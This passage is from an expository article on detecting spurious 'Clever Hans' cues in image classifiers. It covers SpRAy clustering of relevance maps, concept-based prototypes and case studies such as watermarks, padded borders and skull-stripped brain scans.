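| 1 | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 1 |
| 9 (all possible links) | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |

With three links, the eigenvalues jump by 2 after the first and by only 1 after the second, so the early eigenvalues indicate a single cluster. The normalised Laplacian behaves similarly. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 for separate triangles, and 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63 with one link between them.

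Lapuschkin and colleagues show the same effect with artificial data drawn from four bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4 they were no longer all zero, but a clear gap still followed the fourth. At 0.8 the curves overlapped so much that no clear gap remained, even though the points came from four sources. A model may therefore have several strategies even when there is no clear eigengap.

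### Assigning and viewing the clusters

Once the eigengap has suggested a number of clusters, SpRAy assigns each map to one of them. It uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, which together form the spectral embedding. With two separate triangles, for example, the first two eigenvectors place A, B and C at one point and D, E and F at another. An ordinary clustering method such as $k$-means can then label the points. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. (The $k$ in its name is the number of clusters, not the number of neighbours.)

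Lapuschkin and colleagues visualized the result with t-SNE, a method that arranges points in two dimensions so that similar ones stay close together. They computed its input from the same links as the clustering, treating linked maps as close and all others as very far apart. They do not count t-SNE as part of the analysis itself, but users can easily spot a small, isolated group of maps in the plot and inspect a few of them.

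The eigenvalues can also help decide which class to inspect first. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the 20 classes by the second eigenvalue of $L_{\text{sym}}$, since a low value suggests at least two weakly connected clusters. For the Fisher vector model, horses had the lowest value and boats the second lowest, with a noticeable jump in value to the third class, cars.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* calls SpRAy semi-automated, but also says that it summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". Once someone has chosen the settings, a computer can do every step from the LRP maps to the cluster labels, but these labels are only numbers. A person has to judge whether an eigengap is large enough to matter, then look at the images and maps in each cluster and work out what they have in common. Descriptions such as "detects a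 source tag" come from this inspection. Someone also has to decide whether the strategy is valid for the task and test it by editing images.

### Why cluster maps instead of images or activations

If the model relies on a source tag, the tag can dominate the attribution map, even though it covers so few pixels that it hardly affects the distance between two photographs. Clustering the photographs themselves would group them by colour and composition.

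Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the same analysis on the horse photographs, the network's maps and the Fisher vector model's maps. For the photographs and the network's maps, the largest eigengap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates one cluster. The Fisher vector model's maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. All three analyses used the same photographs, so the additional clusters must come from the Fisher vector model or from the way LRP explains it.

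Another option is to look for unusual patterns in a network's activations, the signals its neurons produce for an image. Anders and colleagues tested one such method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They added a small grey patch to 25% of the aeroplane images and trained a network on the result. For comparison, they trained another network on data with a backdoor, where 10% of the training images carried the patch and were all labelled "aeroplane" regardless of what they showed.

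The method scores each image by how far its activations lie along the direction in which the activations vary most. It separated the backdoor images from the rest perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance. For the patched aeroplanes, the AUC was barely above 0.5. Anders and colleagues suggest that the patch was the only evidence for "aeroplane" in most backdoor images, so the network had to react strongly to it, whereas a patched aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane. A Clever Hans cue can therefore be hard to find in activations, but Anders and colleagues did not run SpRAy on the same networks, so the experiment does not show whether clustering maps would have done better.

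### Scaling the method to ImageNet

In work published in revised form in 2022, Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images. They analysed VGG-16, a widely used image network, one class at a time.

All images enter VGG-16 at the same size, so the analysis skipped the pooling and compared complete maps of 224 × 224 pixels. It linked each map to 10 neighbours, because smaller numbers broke the graph into too many pieces and larger ones made little difference. Since each map must link to 10 others, a completely separate cluster needs at least 11 maps. A cue that appears in only five images of a class can still produce a visible clump, but those five maps will always have links to the rest.

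To make the affinity matrix symmetric, Anders and colleagues averaged the two directions instead of taking the maximum. A link counts 1 if each map is among the other's neighbours and 0.5 if only one is. The matrix is sparse. With 1,300 maps and 10 neighbours each, at most 26,000 of the 1.69 million entries, or about 1.5%, can be nonzero. They computed only the 32 most informative eigenvectors, using an iterative method that requires computation proportional to $qn^2$ for $q$ eigenvectors of $n$ maps, instead of $n^3$ for a full decomposition.

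The 2019 version drew the t-SNE plots that people inspect from the table of links. The extended version draws them from the spectral embedding, the same coordinates it uses for clustering, and clusters with different labels overlap much less in these plots. UMAP, a newer method with the same purpose as t-SNE, gave slightly tighter clusters.

### Comparing shapes instead of positions

Euclidean distance compares two maps pixel by pixel. This works well for a watermark that always appears in the same corner, but not for a cue that moves. For example, three maps of a row of five pixels could each have a relevance of 1 on a single pixel (the first, the second or the fifth) and 0 elsewhere. The Euclidean distance between any two of these maps is $\sqrt{2}$, so moving the relevance by one pixel gives the same distance as moving it by four.

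Anders and colleagues therefore also considered Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. It treats each map's relevance as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. The first map is then 1 away from the second and 4 away from the third, so the measure increases with the size of the shift.

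For their maps, they used a variant called Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between points within one map to those within the other. Moving, rotating or mirroring a pattern leaves these distances unchanged, so all three maps in the example count as identical. To apply it to a real image, they took pixels in descending order of relevance until these made up 99% of the total relevance.

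The clusters grouped similar shapes at different positions, such as the faces of great grey owls, but it was much harder to tell what the maps in a cluster had in common. Anders and colleagues returned to Euclidean distance for the rest of their analysis, which seems sensible for finding watermarks and borders, since these tend to stay in one place.

### Attributions from inner layers

LRP passes relevance back from the output through every layer to the pixels, so it can also provide attributions for a network's inner layers. Later layers tend to respond to an object or pattern wherever it appears, so clustering their relevance is another way to group images that share a cue in different positions.

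Anders and colleagues ran SpRAy on the input and on several inner layers of VGG-16. The clusters were most distinct at the input for the laptop and mountain bike classes, but at an inner layer for swimming trunks, so an inspector may have to check several layers.

To find the most distinct clusters, they removed one cluster at a time and measured how much the separation of the remaining ones fell. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters showed ordinary swimming trunks, and the suspicious one, which showed men's upper bodies, ranked third. A distinct cluster therefore needs closer inspection before it can be called a Clever Hans strategy.

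### Ranking classes for inspection

Nobody wants to study the eigenvalues of 1,000 classes by hand. Anders and colleagues replaced this step with a score, $\tau$, based on Fisher discriminant analysis, a classic method for finding the direction along which clusters differ most. They used $k$-means to cluster each class's spectral embedding and then compared two kinds of spread. The between-cluster scatter $S^{(b)}$ measures how far the cluster means lie from the overall mean, and the within-cluster scatter $S^{(w)}$ measures how far the maps lie from their own cluster's mean. Along a direction $v$, the separation is

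$$J(v) = \frac{v^\top S^{(b)} v}{v^\top S^{(w)} v}.$$

For example, suppose one cluster has the values 0, 1 and 2 along $v$ and another has 10, 11 and 12. The cluster means are 1 and 11, and the overall mean is 6, so the between-cluster scatter is $25 + 25 = 50$. Each cluster contributes $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$ to the within-cluster scatter, for a total of 4. The separation is therefore 50/4, or 12.5. If the second cluster had the values 3, 4 and 5 instead, the separation would be 4.5/4, or about 1.1.

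Anders and colleagues took the largest separation over all directions. They repeated this for every number of clusters from 2 to 30 and averaged the results to get the score $\tau$, so the ranking does not depend on a single choice of cluster number. Laptops had the highest score, at 4.77, because the class contains many nearly identical computer-generated pictures. Stethoscopes were next at 1.28, and sliding doors had the lowest score, at 0.41.

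The researchers checked the ranking by looking for possible Clever Hans cues in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, classes with suspected cues tended to have higher scores, and the AUC was high. Among the random classes and the bottom 20, where such cues were rare, the order was close to chance. The researchers acknowledge that their judgment of what counted as a suspected cue was subjective. They conclude that a high score is a good reason to inspect a class, but that a low score does not rule out a Clever Hans cue.

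Planted cues allow a more objective check. Anders and colleagues made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each version, they coloured 20% of the images of one digit and left the rest white. They trained a network on each version, then coloured all the validation images to see whether the colour misled it. SpRAy's score was high for six of the ten digits, and for five of those six, accuracy on the coloured images fell from at least 98% to below 30%. The network for the digit 8 also tended to mistake coloured digits for eights, but its score was close to zero, so SpRAy missed a cue that the network had learned to use.

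In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on CIFAR-10. They trained networks to tell two classes apart and added a small grey box to half the training images of one class. When the box was on test images of the other class, these networks were consistently less accurate than control networks trained without boxes, so they had learned the cue. The score rose considerably in only some of the ten pairings.

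### The ViRelAy viewer

Anders, Neumann and colleagues built three open-source programs for the whole procedure. Zennit computes the attribution maps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. CoRelAy stores intermediate results, so users can change the number of clusters without recomputing the distances between maps.

The ViRelAy screen has a two-dimensional plot in the centre, in which each point is one image's attribution map and each colour is a cluster. The user picks a class, a clustering and a type of plot, such as t-SNE. Hovering over a point shows its image, and selecting several points shows their images side by side below the plot. The user can switch between the original images, their heatmaps, and heatmaps laid over grey versions of the images. A small chart shows the eigenvalues, and another panel lists the clusters with their sizes. The user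 can save a selection or share it as a link.

The developers demonstrate the viewer on the Fisher vector model from 2019. They compare the plots for different classes and find that birds form one fairly even cluster, while horses have several small clusters beside the main one. They then select a small cluster, look for something its images share, and switch to the overlaid heatmaps to check whether the relevance lies on it. Here, it lay on the copyright notice. The developers already knew about the notice, so the demonstration shows how quickly a user can reach it but doesn't test whether someone without that knowledge would recognise it. They recommend starting with small clusters because these may reflect a strategy that the model learned for only a few images.

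### Concept relevance propagation

A heatmap shows where the relevance lies, but not always which feature made that region relevant. If the relevance covers a horse's neck, the prediction may depend on the mane, the colour of the coat or the reins. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) introduced a version of LRP that produces separate maps for different parts of a network.

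Concept relevance propagation works on channels, which are sets of neurons in a convolutional layer that detect the same pattern at every position in the image. Like ordinary LRP, it starts from the score of one class. When it reaches a chosen layer, it keeps only the relevance of one or more chosen channels, sets the rest to zero, and continues down to the pixels. The resulting map shows where in the image those channels contributed evidence for the class.

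Suppose the horse score is 10, and the relevance in a late layer divides into 6 for a channel that responds to printed text, 3 for one that responds to manes and 1 for all the others. Keeping only the text channel produces a map with a total relevance of 6, most of it probably on the source tag. Keeping only the mane channel produces a map with a total of 3. The maps for all the channels add up to the ordinary relevance map, because LRP divides each neuron's relevance in fixed proportions. (As with ordinary LRP, some rules lose part of the relevance along the way.)

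Channels have no labels such as "text" or "mane", so a person works out what a channel responds to by looking at the images in which it received the most relevance. These can differ from the images that activate it most, because a channel can react strongly to something that doesn't influence the prediction. In an example from the 2022 paper, four channels all responded to things like keyboard keys and round buttons. Their activations were similar, but their relevance suggested that the network uses them to make fine distinctions, such as between remote controls and laptops.

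### Clustering by concept

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, used relevance in inner layers to group predictions by what the model relied on rather than where it appeared in the image. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations, adds up each channel's relevance over all positions for each training image of a class. Each image then has a list with one number per channel, such as 6 for text, 3 for manes and 1 for grass. Because the sum ignores position, a tag in the left corner and the same tag in the right corner produce similar lists, although their pixel maps in SpRAy would be far apart.

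The method then fits a Gaussian mixture model to the lists of each class, treating them as a blend of several bell-shaped clouds:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Here $\nu$ is an image's list of channel relevances and $k$ is the class. Each cloud $i$ has a centre $\mu_i^k$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$ that describes its shape, and a weight $\lambda_i^k$ that gives its share of the class. Dreyer and colleagues treat each cloud as one strategy and call its centre a prototype. The centre is an average that may not match any real image, so they illustrate it with the closest training image.

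A new prediction is then an outlier if its list $\nu$ is improbable under all the prototypes. The difference from the nearest prototype, $\nu - \mu_i^k$, shows which concepts the model used more or less than usual. In one picture of a flamingo, water had more relevance than in the prototype and the colour red had less. SpRAy groups a fixed set of maps and has no such built-in test for new images.

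Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether relevance separates strategies better than activations do. They took eight related animal classes at a time, gave each class one prototype, and checked how often unseen images matched the prototype of their own class. This worked for 56% to 71% of images with LRP relevance, depending on the network, and for 25% to 42% with activations. Guessing would give 12.5%. However, activations produced slightly more stable prototypes when the researchers changed the training images. The test also used classes as stand-ins for strategies, and it may be easier to tell a leopard from a lynx than to distinguish two ways of recognising the same animal.

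Looking only at outliers can miss a cue that appears in most of a class's images, because the cue can become part of the prototype itself, as Dreyer and colleagues found with a watermark in ImageNet's "carton" class. An inspector should therefore look at the most relevant channels of every prototype as well as the predictions that fit no prototype.

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends the approach to models that outline objects or draw boxes around them. Each outline or box gets its own list of channel relevances, so one image can contribute several predictions to the clustering.

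The user still has to choose the number of prototypes. With more prototypes, the method assigns images more accurately and finds more outliers, but the prototypes become less stable. Small clusters are especially unstable because estimating a covariance matrix requires many examples. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so a full covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images. A strategy that the model uses for a few dozen images may be too rare to get a reliable prototype of its own.

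## What grouping attribution maps has revealed

Researchers have used SpRAy both to recover known strategies and to look for new ones. Recovering a known strategy helps check the method. Finding a new one is better evidence that clustering adds something to reading the maps one at a time, if a separate test confirms that the model relies on that strategy.

### Four clusters of horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the source tags on the PASCAL VOC horse photographs when they clustered the Fisher vector model's maps. The maps formed four clusters. One had relevance on the horse and rider, and another had it on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding competitions. The remaining two had relevance on the source tag, one in portrait-oriented pictures and the other in landscape-oriented pictures.

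One cue produced two clusters because its position on the maps differed, so the number of clusters is not a reliable count of cues. A tag can cover different cells of SpRAy's 20 × 20 grid depending on the shape of the picture. For example, a tag 72 pixels wide would span four columns of the grid in a portrait picture 360 pixels wide, where each column covers 18 pixels, but only three in a landscape picture 480 pixels wide, where each column covers 24 pixels.

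Only the two tag clusters were clearly separate from the main group in the t-SNE plot. They also have the best independent evidence, because removing and adding tags changed the model's predictions. The evidence that the model uses hurdles comes from the maps and from its higher success rate on pictures with hurdles, which could be partly due to the horses' pose.

The neural network's maps for the same photographs formed a single cluster. Within it, maps dominated by a horse and rider tended to lie apart from maps with a lot of evidence against "horse", but there was no separate group for tags or hurdles. This fits the earlier finding that removing the tag hardly affected the network.

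The Fisher vector model's attribution maps for boats formed a main group and one or two smaller groups loosely connected to it. The smaller groups reflected the model's reliance on water, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed, and many of the predictions in them were correct.

### Aeroplanes and padded borders

Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the neural network's maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image.

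The researchers added the padding because the network only accepts square images. They shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longest side, repeated the pixels at its edges to make it square, and cropped it to the central 227 × 227 pixels. A 4:3 landscape photograph shrinks to 256 × 192 pixels, so it needs 32 extra rows at the top and 32 at the bottom. Cropping removes 29 rows in total, leaving 35 rows of padding, about 15% of the input. If the photograph shows an aeroplane in flight, these rows are mostly plain blue.

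The aeroplane class stood out for large gaps between several of its smallest eigenvalues, which suggested several distinct strategies, although its second eigenvalue was only the third-lowest among the network's 20 classes. In the t-SNE plot, a small cluster of maps had strong relevance along the top and bottom borders.

Clustering the photographs themselves also separated aeroplanes in a clear blue sky from aeroplanes on the ground at airports, but this alone would have given no reason to suspect the padding. The outside-inside ratio did not reveal it either, because the network's relevance for aeroplanes lay mostly on the aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network used the border consistently but did not mainly depend on it.

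To test this, they made the photographs square in five other ways and compared the resulting "aeroplane" scores with those for copied borders:

- mirroring the picture's content into the padding
- cropping the largest possible square from the centre
- filling the padding with sky blue
- filling it with one random colour per picture
- filling it with random noise

All five methods lowered the average score for pictures of aeroplanes. Noise lowered it the most. A plain random colour lowered it less, and sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour and less than cropping. The network therefore seems to respond to plain borders, especially blue ones.

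The maps changed in the same way. Random noise removed the relevance at the border, while the centre of the map barely changed. In the two aeroplane pictures that Lapuschkin and colleagues show, sky-blue padding slightly raised the score. It also strengthened or created relevance at the border, although the colour did not match the real background.

The network had trained on pictures with copied borders, so any other padding might have lowered these scores simply by being unfamiliar. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore repeated the test on all the pictures without an aeroplane. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the "aeroplane" score again, but plain padding in a suitable colour raised it. Unfamiliarity alone would not explain why the score for one particular class rose.

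They then split these pictures into about 3,800 in landscape format, which need padding at the top and bottom, and about 900 in portrait format, which need it at the sides. Plain padding raised the "aeroplane" score more at the top and bottom than at the sides. Relevance in the aeroplane maps was also strong at the top and bottom and weak at the sides. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest this is because a photographer who tilts the camera up at an aeroplane leaves rooftops and other objects near the ground out of the picture.

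The test measured changes in the score, not how many pictures changed class. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera pointed at the sky might cause many false detections of aeroplanes, but they did not test this. The case also doesn't measure how much better clustering is than reading maps manually, because the researchers had already examined the network once. It is still the clearest example of clustering leading to a cue that manual inspection had missed, and the padding tests support it well.

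The Fisher vector model had a different strategy for aeroplanes. It responded to plain background in the upper half of the picture, especially at the top left, and objects that interrupted this background lowered the aeroplane score. The strategy was visible on close inspection of the t-SNE plot but much less apparent in the eigenvalues, so someone who looked only for eigengaps could have missed it.

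### Phases of Atari games

Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered maps from about 95 seconds of play in each of two Atari games. The Breakout maps formed two or three clusters. The largest came from early in the game, when the wall was mostly intact, and another came from the end, after the agent had dug its tunnel.

The Video Pinball maps formed three main clusters. One covered the agent moving the ball towards the pipe at the top right, which it did about 30% of the time. The other two covered it bouncing the ball through the pipe at the top left, which it did about 50% of the time, with the ball high in one cluster and low in the other.

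Clustering the game frames instead of the attribution maps produced many more small groups, mostly of frames from the same few moments. The researchers had already seen the agents go through these phases, so the result mainly shows that clustering can recover them. Successive frames in a single recording look alike, so some grouping by time is expected.

### Watermarks, borders and mannequins in ImageNet

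Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used the extended version of SpRAy on VGG-16, the ImageNet network. Many of the suspicious clusters reflected how people had produced or edited the pictures:

- **Laptop:** one cluster showed the lid of the same computer-generated laptop, always from the same angle and on a white background, with different designs printed on it.
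- **Mountain bike:** the pictures had a distinctive grey border and a watermark.
- **Garbage truck:** an isolated cluster shared a watermark in the bottom left corner.
- **Carton:** the pictures had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin letters at the bottom right.
- **Stole:** one cluster showed mannequins wearing stoles, with high relevance on the mannequins' heads. A few other pictures had rounded corners.
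- **Jigsaw puzzle:** the pictures shared a pattern of puzzle-piece shapes.
- **Ocarina:** the pictures shared a colourful pattern, which varied a lot from one to another.
- **Swimming trunks:** one cluster showed men's upper bodies.

These examples do not cover the whole dataset, and whether some of them count as Clever Hans strategies depends on what one accepts as a valid feature. The jigsaw pattern is debatable, because the cuts between the pieces are much of what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle.

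To test whether the cues mattered, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 for ten epochs on 100 of the classes. They then added one cue at a time to every validation picture. If the model relies on a watermark to recognise cartons, adding it to pictures of other things should make the model mistake some of them for cartons, lowering accuracy. The effects differed greatly between cues.

| Class the cue came from | Cue added to every picture | Effect on accuracy |
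|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Puzzle-piece pattern | Collapse |
| Carton | Chinese characters in the centre | Clear drop |
| Stole | Mannequin head | Small drop |
| Garbage truck | Watermark at the bottom left | Slight drop |
| Carton | Latin letters at the bottom right | Slight drop |
| Stole | Rounded corners | Little effect |

Accuracy may have collapsed with the jigsaw pattern partly because the pattern damages the pictures. Even a model trained to ignore it reached only about 50% accuracy when every picture had the pattern.

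Anders and colleagues offer explanations for some of the weak effects. The Latin watermark appears in many ImageNet classes, so it does little to distinguish cartons from other classes, and cropping during training may often have removed it. The rounded corners are small and appear in only a few pictures. The garbage truck result surprised them, because the cluster was so distinct and its maps had high relevance on the watermark.

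One possible reason is that accuracy only changes when another class outscores the correct one. Suppose a watermark raises the "garbage truck" score from 1 to 4 in a picture of a panda, where the "panda" score is 12. The attribution map for "garbage truck" would show the watermark's contribution, but the model would still predict "panda." A distinct cluster may therefore point to a feature that affects the model's scores but seldom changes its predictions.

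### Testing cues inside the network

Some cues have no fixed appearance that a researcher can paste into a picture, so Anders and colleagues also tested cues with concept activation vectors. A concept activation vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a concept or cue. To find one, they collected pictures of a class with and without the cue, guided by the clusters, and trained a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. Adding the vector to another picture's activations imitates the presence of the cue.

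They tested the vector for the mannequin heads on pictures from 100 classes. They divided each picture's class scores by the largest absolute score, so that the scores lay between −1 and 1. Adding the vector at an intermediate layer lowered the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the average score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. For the laptop lid, adding the vector at the input lowered both the correct class's score and the "laptop" score, but "laptop" gained relative to the correct class.

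This shows that the vector favours the class, but not that it represents the intended cue. A vector learned from mannequins wearing stoles could also represent part of the stole. To check, the researchers computed relevance maps for the linear classifier itself. The maps highlighted both the heads and the stoles at the intermediate layer, but almost exclusively the heads at a later layer.

The check also exposed problems with other cues. The vector for the ocarinas did not seem to capture the whole pattern. The stole pictures with rounded corners all show the same person in the same blue stole, so comparing them with other stole pictures cannot separate the effect of the corners from that of the stole. An inspector who finds such a cluster faces the same difficulty, because all the pictures in it share several features.

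### Cues that researchers already knew in skin and face pictures

Anders and colleagues also studied two cues they did not find by clustering. In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs, colourful plasters appear only next to melanocytic naevi, which are benign. A classifier that relies on the plasters could therefore overlook skin cancer in a patient wearing one.

A VGG-16 network trained on these photographs reached a test accuracy of 82.15%. When the researchers added a vector for the plasters at a late layer, the average probability of the naevus class rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Relevance maps for this vector precisely highlighted the plasters at the late layer but were more diffuse at an earlier one.

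The other cue was shirt collars in Adience, a collection of face photographs. In the training data, collars are common in pictures labelled "male" and rare in those labelled "female". A network trained to predict gender was 94.02% accurate. Adding a collar vector raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94.

Anders and colleagues selected the examples with and without collars by hand, all from pictures labelled "male". The resulting vector also responded to uncovered ears, and it was less reliable for women, sometimes responding to the outline of long hair as if it were a collar. Part of the rise may therefore come from other features that often appear with collars.

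### Skull-stripping in brain scans

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied a cue that is less obvious than most of those in photographs. It arises when software prepares a brain scan for analysis by skull-stripping, which removes everything outside the brain. Skull-stripping often improves classifiers for Alzheimer's disease, but it also creates a sharp outline around the brain that the original scan does not have.

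Their sample had 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 scans from 201 people without the disease, matched by age and sex. All came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large public research collection. The researchers kept all scans of the same person together when they split the data into training and test sets, so that a network could not score well by recognising individuals.

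They prepared the scans in eight ways, with and without the skull and at four levels of detail. One level kept the full range of brightness. For the other three, they turned every point darker than a threshold black and every other point white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter and leaves only shapes. The lowest threshold keeps nearly all the tissue, so a scan without the skull becomes little more than a silhouette of the brain. Higher thresholds also show the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities inside the brain, and the highest shows the hippocampus too, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

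Tinauer and colleagues trained the same small three-dimensional network 30 times on each version, with ten divisions of the data and three random starting points. They also tested the networks on scans from their own hospital. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

| Threshold (share of the white matter peak) | Whole head, ADNI | Whole head, local | Skull-stripped, ADNI | Skull-stripped, local |
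|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full brightness) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 81.6 | 72.9 |
| 13.75% | about 62.5 | 52.5 | 78.1 | 58.5 |
| 27.5% | 72.7 | 51.9 | 79.6 | 52.2 |
| 41.25% | 78.0 | 69.5 | 81.6 | about 68 |

On the ADNI scans, skull-stripping raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. Reducing the stripped brains to silhouettes by removing all their internal contrast then lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the networks could evidently do nearly as well from shape alone. In the maps for stripped scans, relevance lay mostly at the edge of the brain, and the maps for silhouettes resembled those for full-brightness brains.

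Tinauer and colleagues also compared the networks' errors on the same test scans. Fewer than 10% of the comparisons between the full-brightness stripped scans and their black-and-white versions showed a statistically significant difference. But each test set contained only about 300 scans, so small differences could have gone undetected.

The results on the local scans cast doubt on the benefit of skull-stripping. With full brightness, the accuracy of networks trained on stripped scans fell to 72.9%, almost the same as the 72.3% for whole heads. The researchers found that stripping had introduced a systematic difference in measured brain volume between the ADNI scans and the local ones, which may have caused errors in networks that relied on volume. But this cannot fully explain the results for the black-and-white scans, because at the two lower thresholds accuracy was also close to chance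 for whole heads.

Whether the outline counts as a spurious cue depends on the task. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use brain volume in diagnosis, so an outline can contain valid information. Tinauer and colleagues call it a shortcut because they wanted the networks to learn more specific changes in the tissue, and because the sharp edge comes from the software.

Clustering was a secondary part of this study. The researchers reduced the scans and relevance maps to 2 mm resolution and applied SpRAy to each of the eight versions. For the networks trained on whole heads with the highest threshold, the clusters matched the diagnoses. One cluster corresponded to people without the disease. Another corresponded to patients and had relevance in the left insular cortex, a region deep in the side of the brain. A third was similar but also had relevance in the skull, which the researchers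 had not expected.

For full-brightness stripped scans, the clusters did not match the diagnosis. Tinauer and colleagues suggest that stripping may have introduced a bias that changed which features the network used. The clusters alone are weak evidence for this, since a network can use the same region in patients and healthy people and still classify them correctly. The comparisons between stripped, unstripped and black-and-white scans are much more direct evidence.

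They also clustered the maps of misclassified scans. For the full-brightness stripped version, the healthy people whom the network had labelled as patients fell into two groups, one with distinctive relevance in the temporal lobe and the other with more prominent ventricles. The patients it had missed formed a single group.

The attribution maps marked the skull as relevant in the whole-head scans, but it is still unclear whether the network relied on it. Networks trained on skull-stripped versions of the same black-and-white scans were slightly more accurate (81.6% against 78.0%), so a network can classify the scans without the skull. But those networks were never trained with a skull, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the original network used it. Testing that would require changing the skull in a scan and measuring how the original network's prediction changes.

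## Whether people notice a spurious cue they were not told about

In several of the cases so far, researchers knew the cue before anyone read a map. Ribeiro and colleagues chose snow as the cue that would separate wolves from huskies, and Anders and colleagues already knew about the plasters in the skin photographs. Adebayo and colleagues doubt that maps help someone who does not already suspect a particular cue.

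### The sceptics' argument

In their example, an engineer receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. Attribution maps could alert her if she opens an X-ray with a tag and sees relevance on it, or opens one without a tag and notices something odd about the map. She also has to choose the right score to explain. If the network distinguishes five grades of arthritis, each X-ray has five maps, and the tag may support only one of the grades.

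An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the tag knows which X-rays to open and which score to explain. Without that suspicion, she has to find the right X-rays and score by chance, then realise that the highlighted tag is a problem.

Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the source tag on the horse photographs from the maps, which is the best evidence among the manual inspections that people can notice a spurious cue they were not told about. But the pictures they were looking at contained the tag, as did about a fifth of the class. We also can't tell from a published discovery how many other people read similar maps without noticing a cue.

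Adebayo and colleagues point to several user studies in which people struggled to diagnose models from explanations. In one, LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output for new images.

### Maps of models with a planted cue

To test the argument, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class. The cue was a tag with a hospital's initials, a stripe made of two vertical bars, or a blur over the background.

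They then checked that each network had really learned its cue. Their spurious score starts with images that lack the cue and that the model assigns to some other class. It is the share of these images that the model moves to the cue's class when the researchers add the cue:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{cue's class after adding the cue} \mid \text{another class before})$$

If adding the tag to 100 such hand X-rays makes the model label 90 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

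They made maps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They compared the maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Two random images score far below 0.1.

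Known-signal detection compares a spurious model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value means that a reader who knows where to look can find the cue using the method.

The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious model's attribution maps with a normal model's on images without the cue. This simulates an engineer who only sees X-rays without the tag. If the value is high, the two models' maps look similar, so she has no reason to worry about the defective one.

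The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of images that contain the cue. A high value suggests that a reader might wrongly conclude that a sound model relies on the cue. Two maps can also be similar because both highlight the hand, so a second version compares the normal model's map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue.

Each cell gives the values for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

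| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 |
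| Tag, false alarm against ideal map | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |
| Stripe, known signal (hands only) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 / 0.13 / 0.29 | 0.20 / 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.19 / 0.17 / 0.31 | 0.13 / 0.31 / 0.35 |
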